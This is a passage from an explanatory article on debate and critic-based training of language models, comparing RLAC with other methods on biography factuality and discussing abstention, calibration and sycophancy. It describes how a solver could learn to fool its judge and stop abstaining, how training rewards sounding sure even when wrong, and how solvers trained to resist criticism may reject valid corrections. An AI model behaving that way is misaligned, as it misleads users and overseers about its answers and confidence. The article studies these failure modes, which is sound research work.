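|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 |
| ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 |
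| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 |

Models trained with RLAC wrote biographies with a half to a third as many false facts as models trained with the reward model ArmoRM, and at least as many correct ones. RLAC consulted Wikipedia during training and ArmoRM did not, which probably explains most of the difference, since FactTune-FS also consulted Wikipedia and did almost as well as RLAC. The critic's clearest contribution was to pick out the facts worth checking. On the larger model, RLAC needed 76,800 checks, while FactTune-FS needed nearly 439,000.

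The paper also concludes that trained critics work better than fixed ones, which agrees with DeepMind's preliminary runs. In RLAC, though, the critic gains nothing by exaggerating, because the outside program decides whether a fact is false, so there is no judge to persuade.

A critic can also learn to help the model improve its answer rather than to win a debate. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic earns a reward only if its comment identifies a real weakness, the model acts on the comment and the revision improves on that point. The critic and the model take turns learning, so that the comments adapt as the model's abilities change. The reward removes the critic's incentive to exaggerate, but it requires a reliable way to recognise real weaknesses, which debate was supposed to provide.

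### The traits nobody measured

Judging by its rewards, DeepMind's version of debate discourages abstention even more than an ordinary verifiable reward does. The solver's prompt states that every question has a solution. The solver receives a negative reward if it gives no final answer, but 0 if it gives a wrong answer that the judge unanimously rejects. A reply of "I don't know" would therefore earn less than a hopeless guess.

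A developer could give the solver a reason to abstain by giving abstentions a fixed reward *a* between 0 and 1. Answering would then have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the solver's expected share of the votes is above *a*. But that share reflects the chance of persuading the judge, which matches the chance of being right only while the judge is reliable. If the solver learned to fool the judge, it would also learn to stop abstaining.

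Debate training could improve or worsen calibration. The solver does not state a confidence, and the judge rules only on whether the answer is right. Training rewards the solver for sounding sure if that tone wins votes, as it did in the baseline. A critic might reduce this reward by pointing out claims the solver had not justified, but training also rewards the critic for sounding sure, even when it is wrong.

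The third turn is relevant to sycophancy because its prompt tells the solver to argue as hard as it can against the criticism, so the solver practises defending its answer whether or not the critic is right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models trained only to resist persuasion became much worse at accepting valid corrections. A solver trained on replies might also become worse at accepting valid corrections from users. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, but they list sycophancy as a subject for future work.

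*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two passes of GRPO with a fixed, deliberately sycophantic reward raised the ECE of Qwen3-8B by 0.006, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite the title, the experiment does not show a collapse in calibration, and it had no group trained with a critic.

Adding the missing measurements would take little extra training. A researcher could save two versions of DeepMind's solver at equal accuracy, one trained with the critic and one without, and measure the confidence each reports on new problems. The researcher could also test both versions on unanswerable questions and with users who dispute right and wrong solutions equally often. The test with disputed solutions would also need a version trained with the third turn, because only that turn teaches the solver how to respond to an objection.
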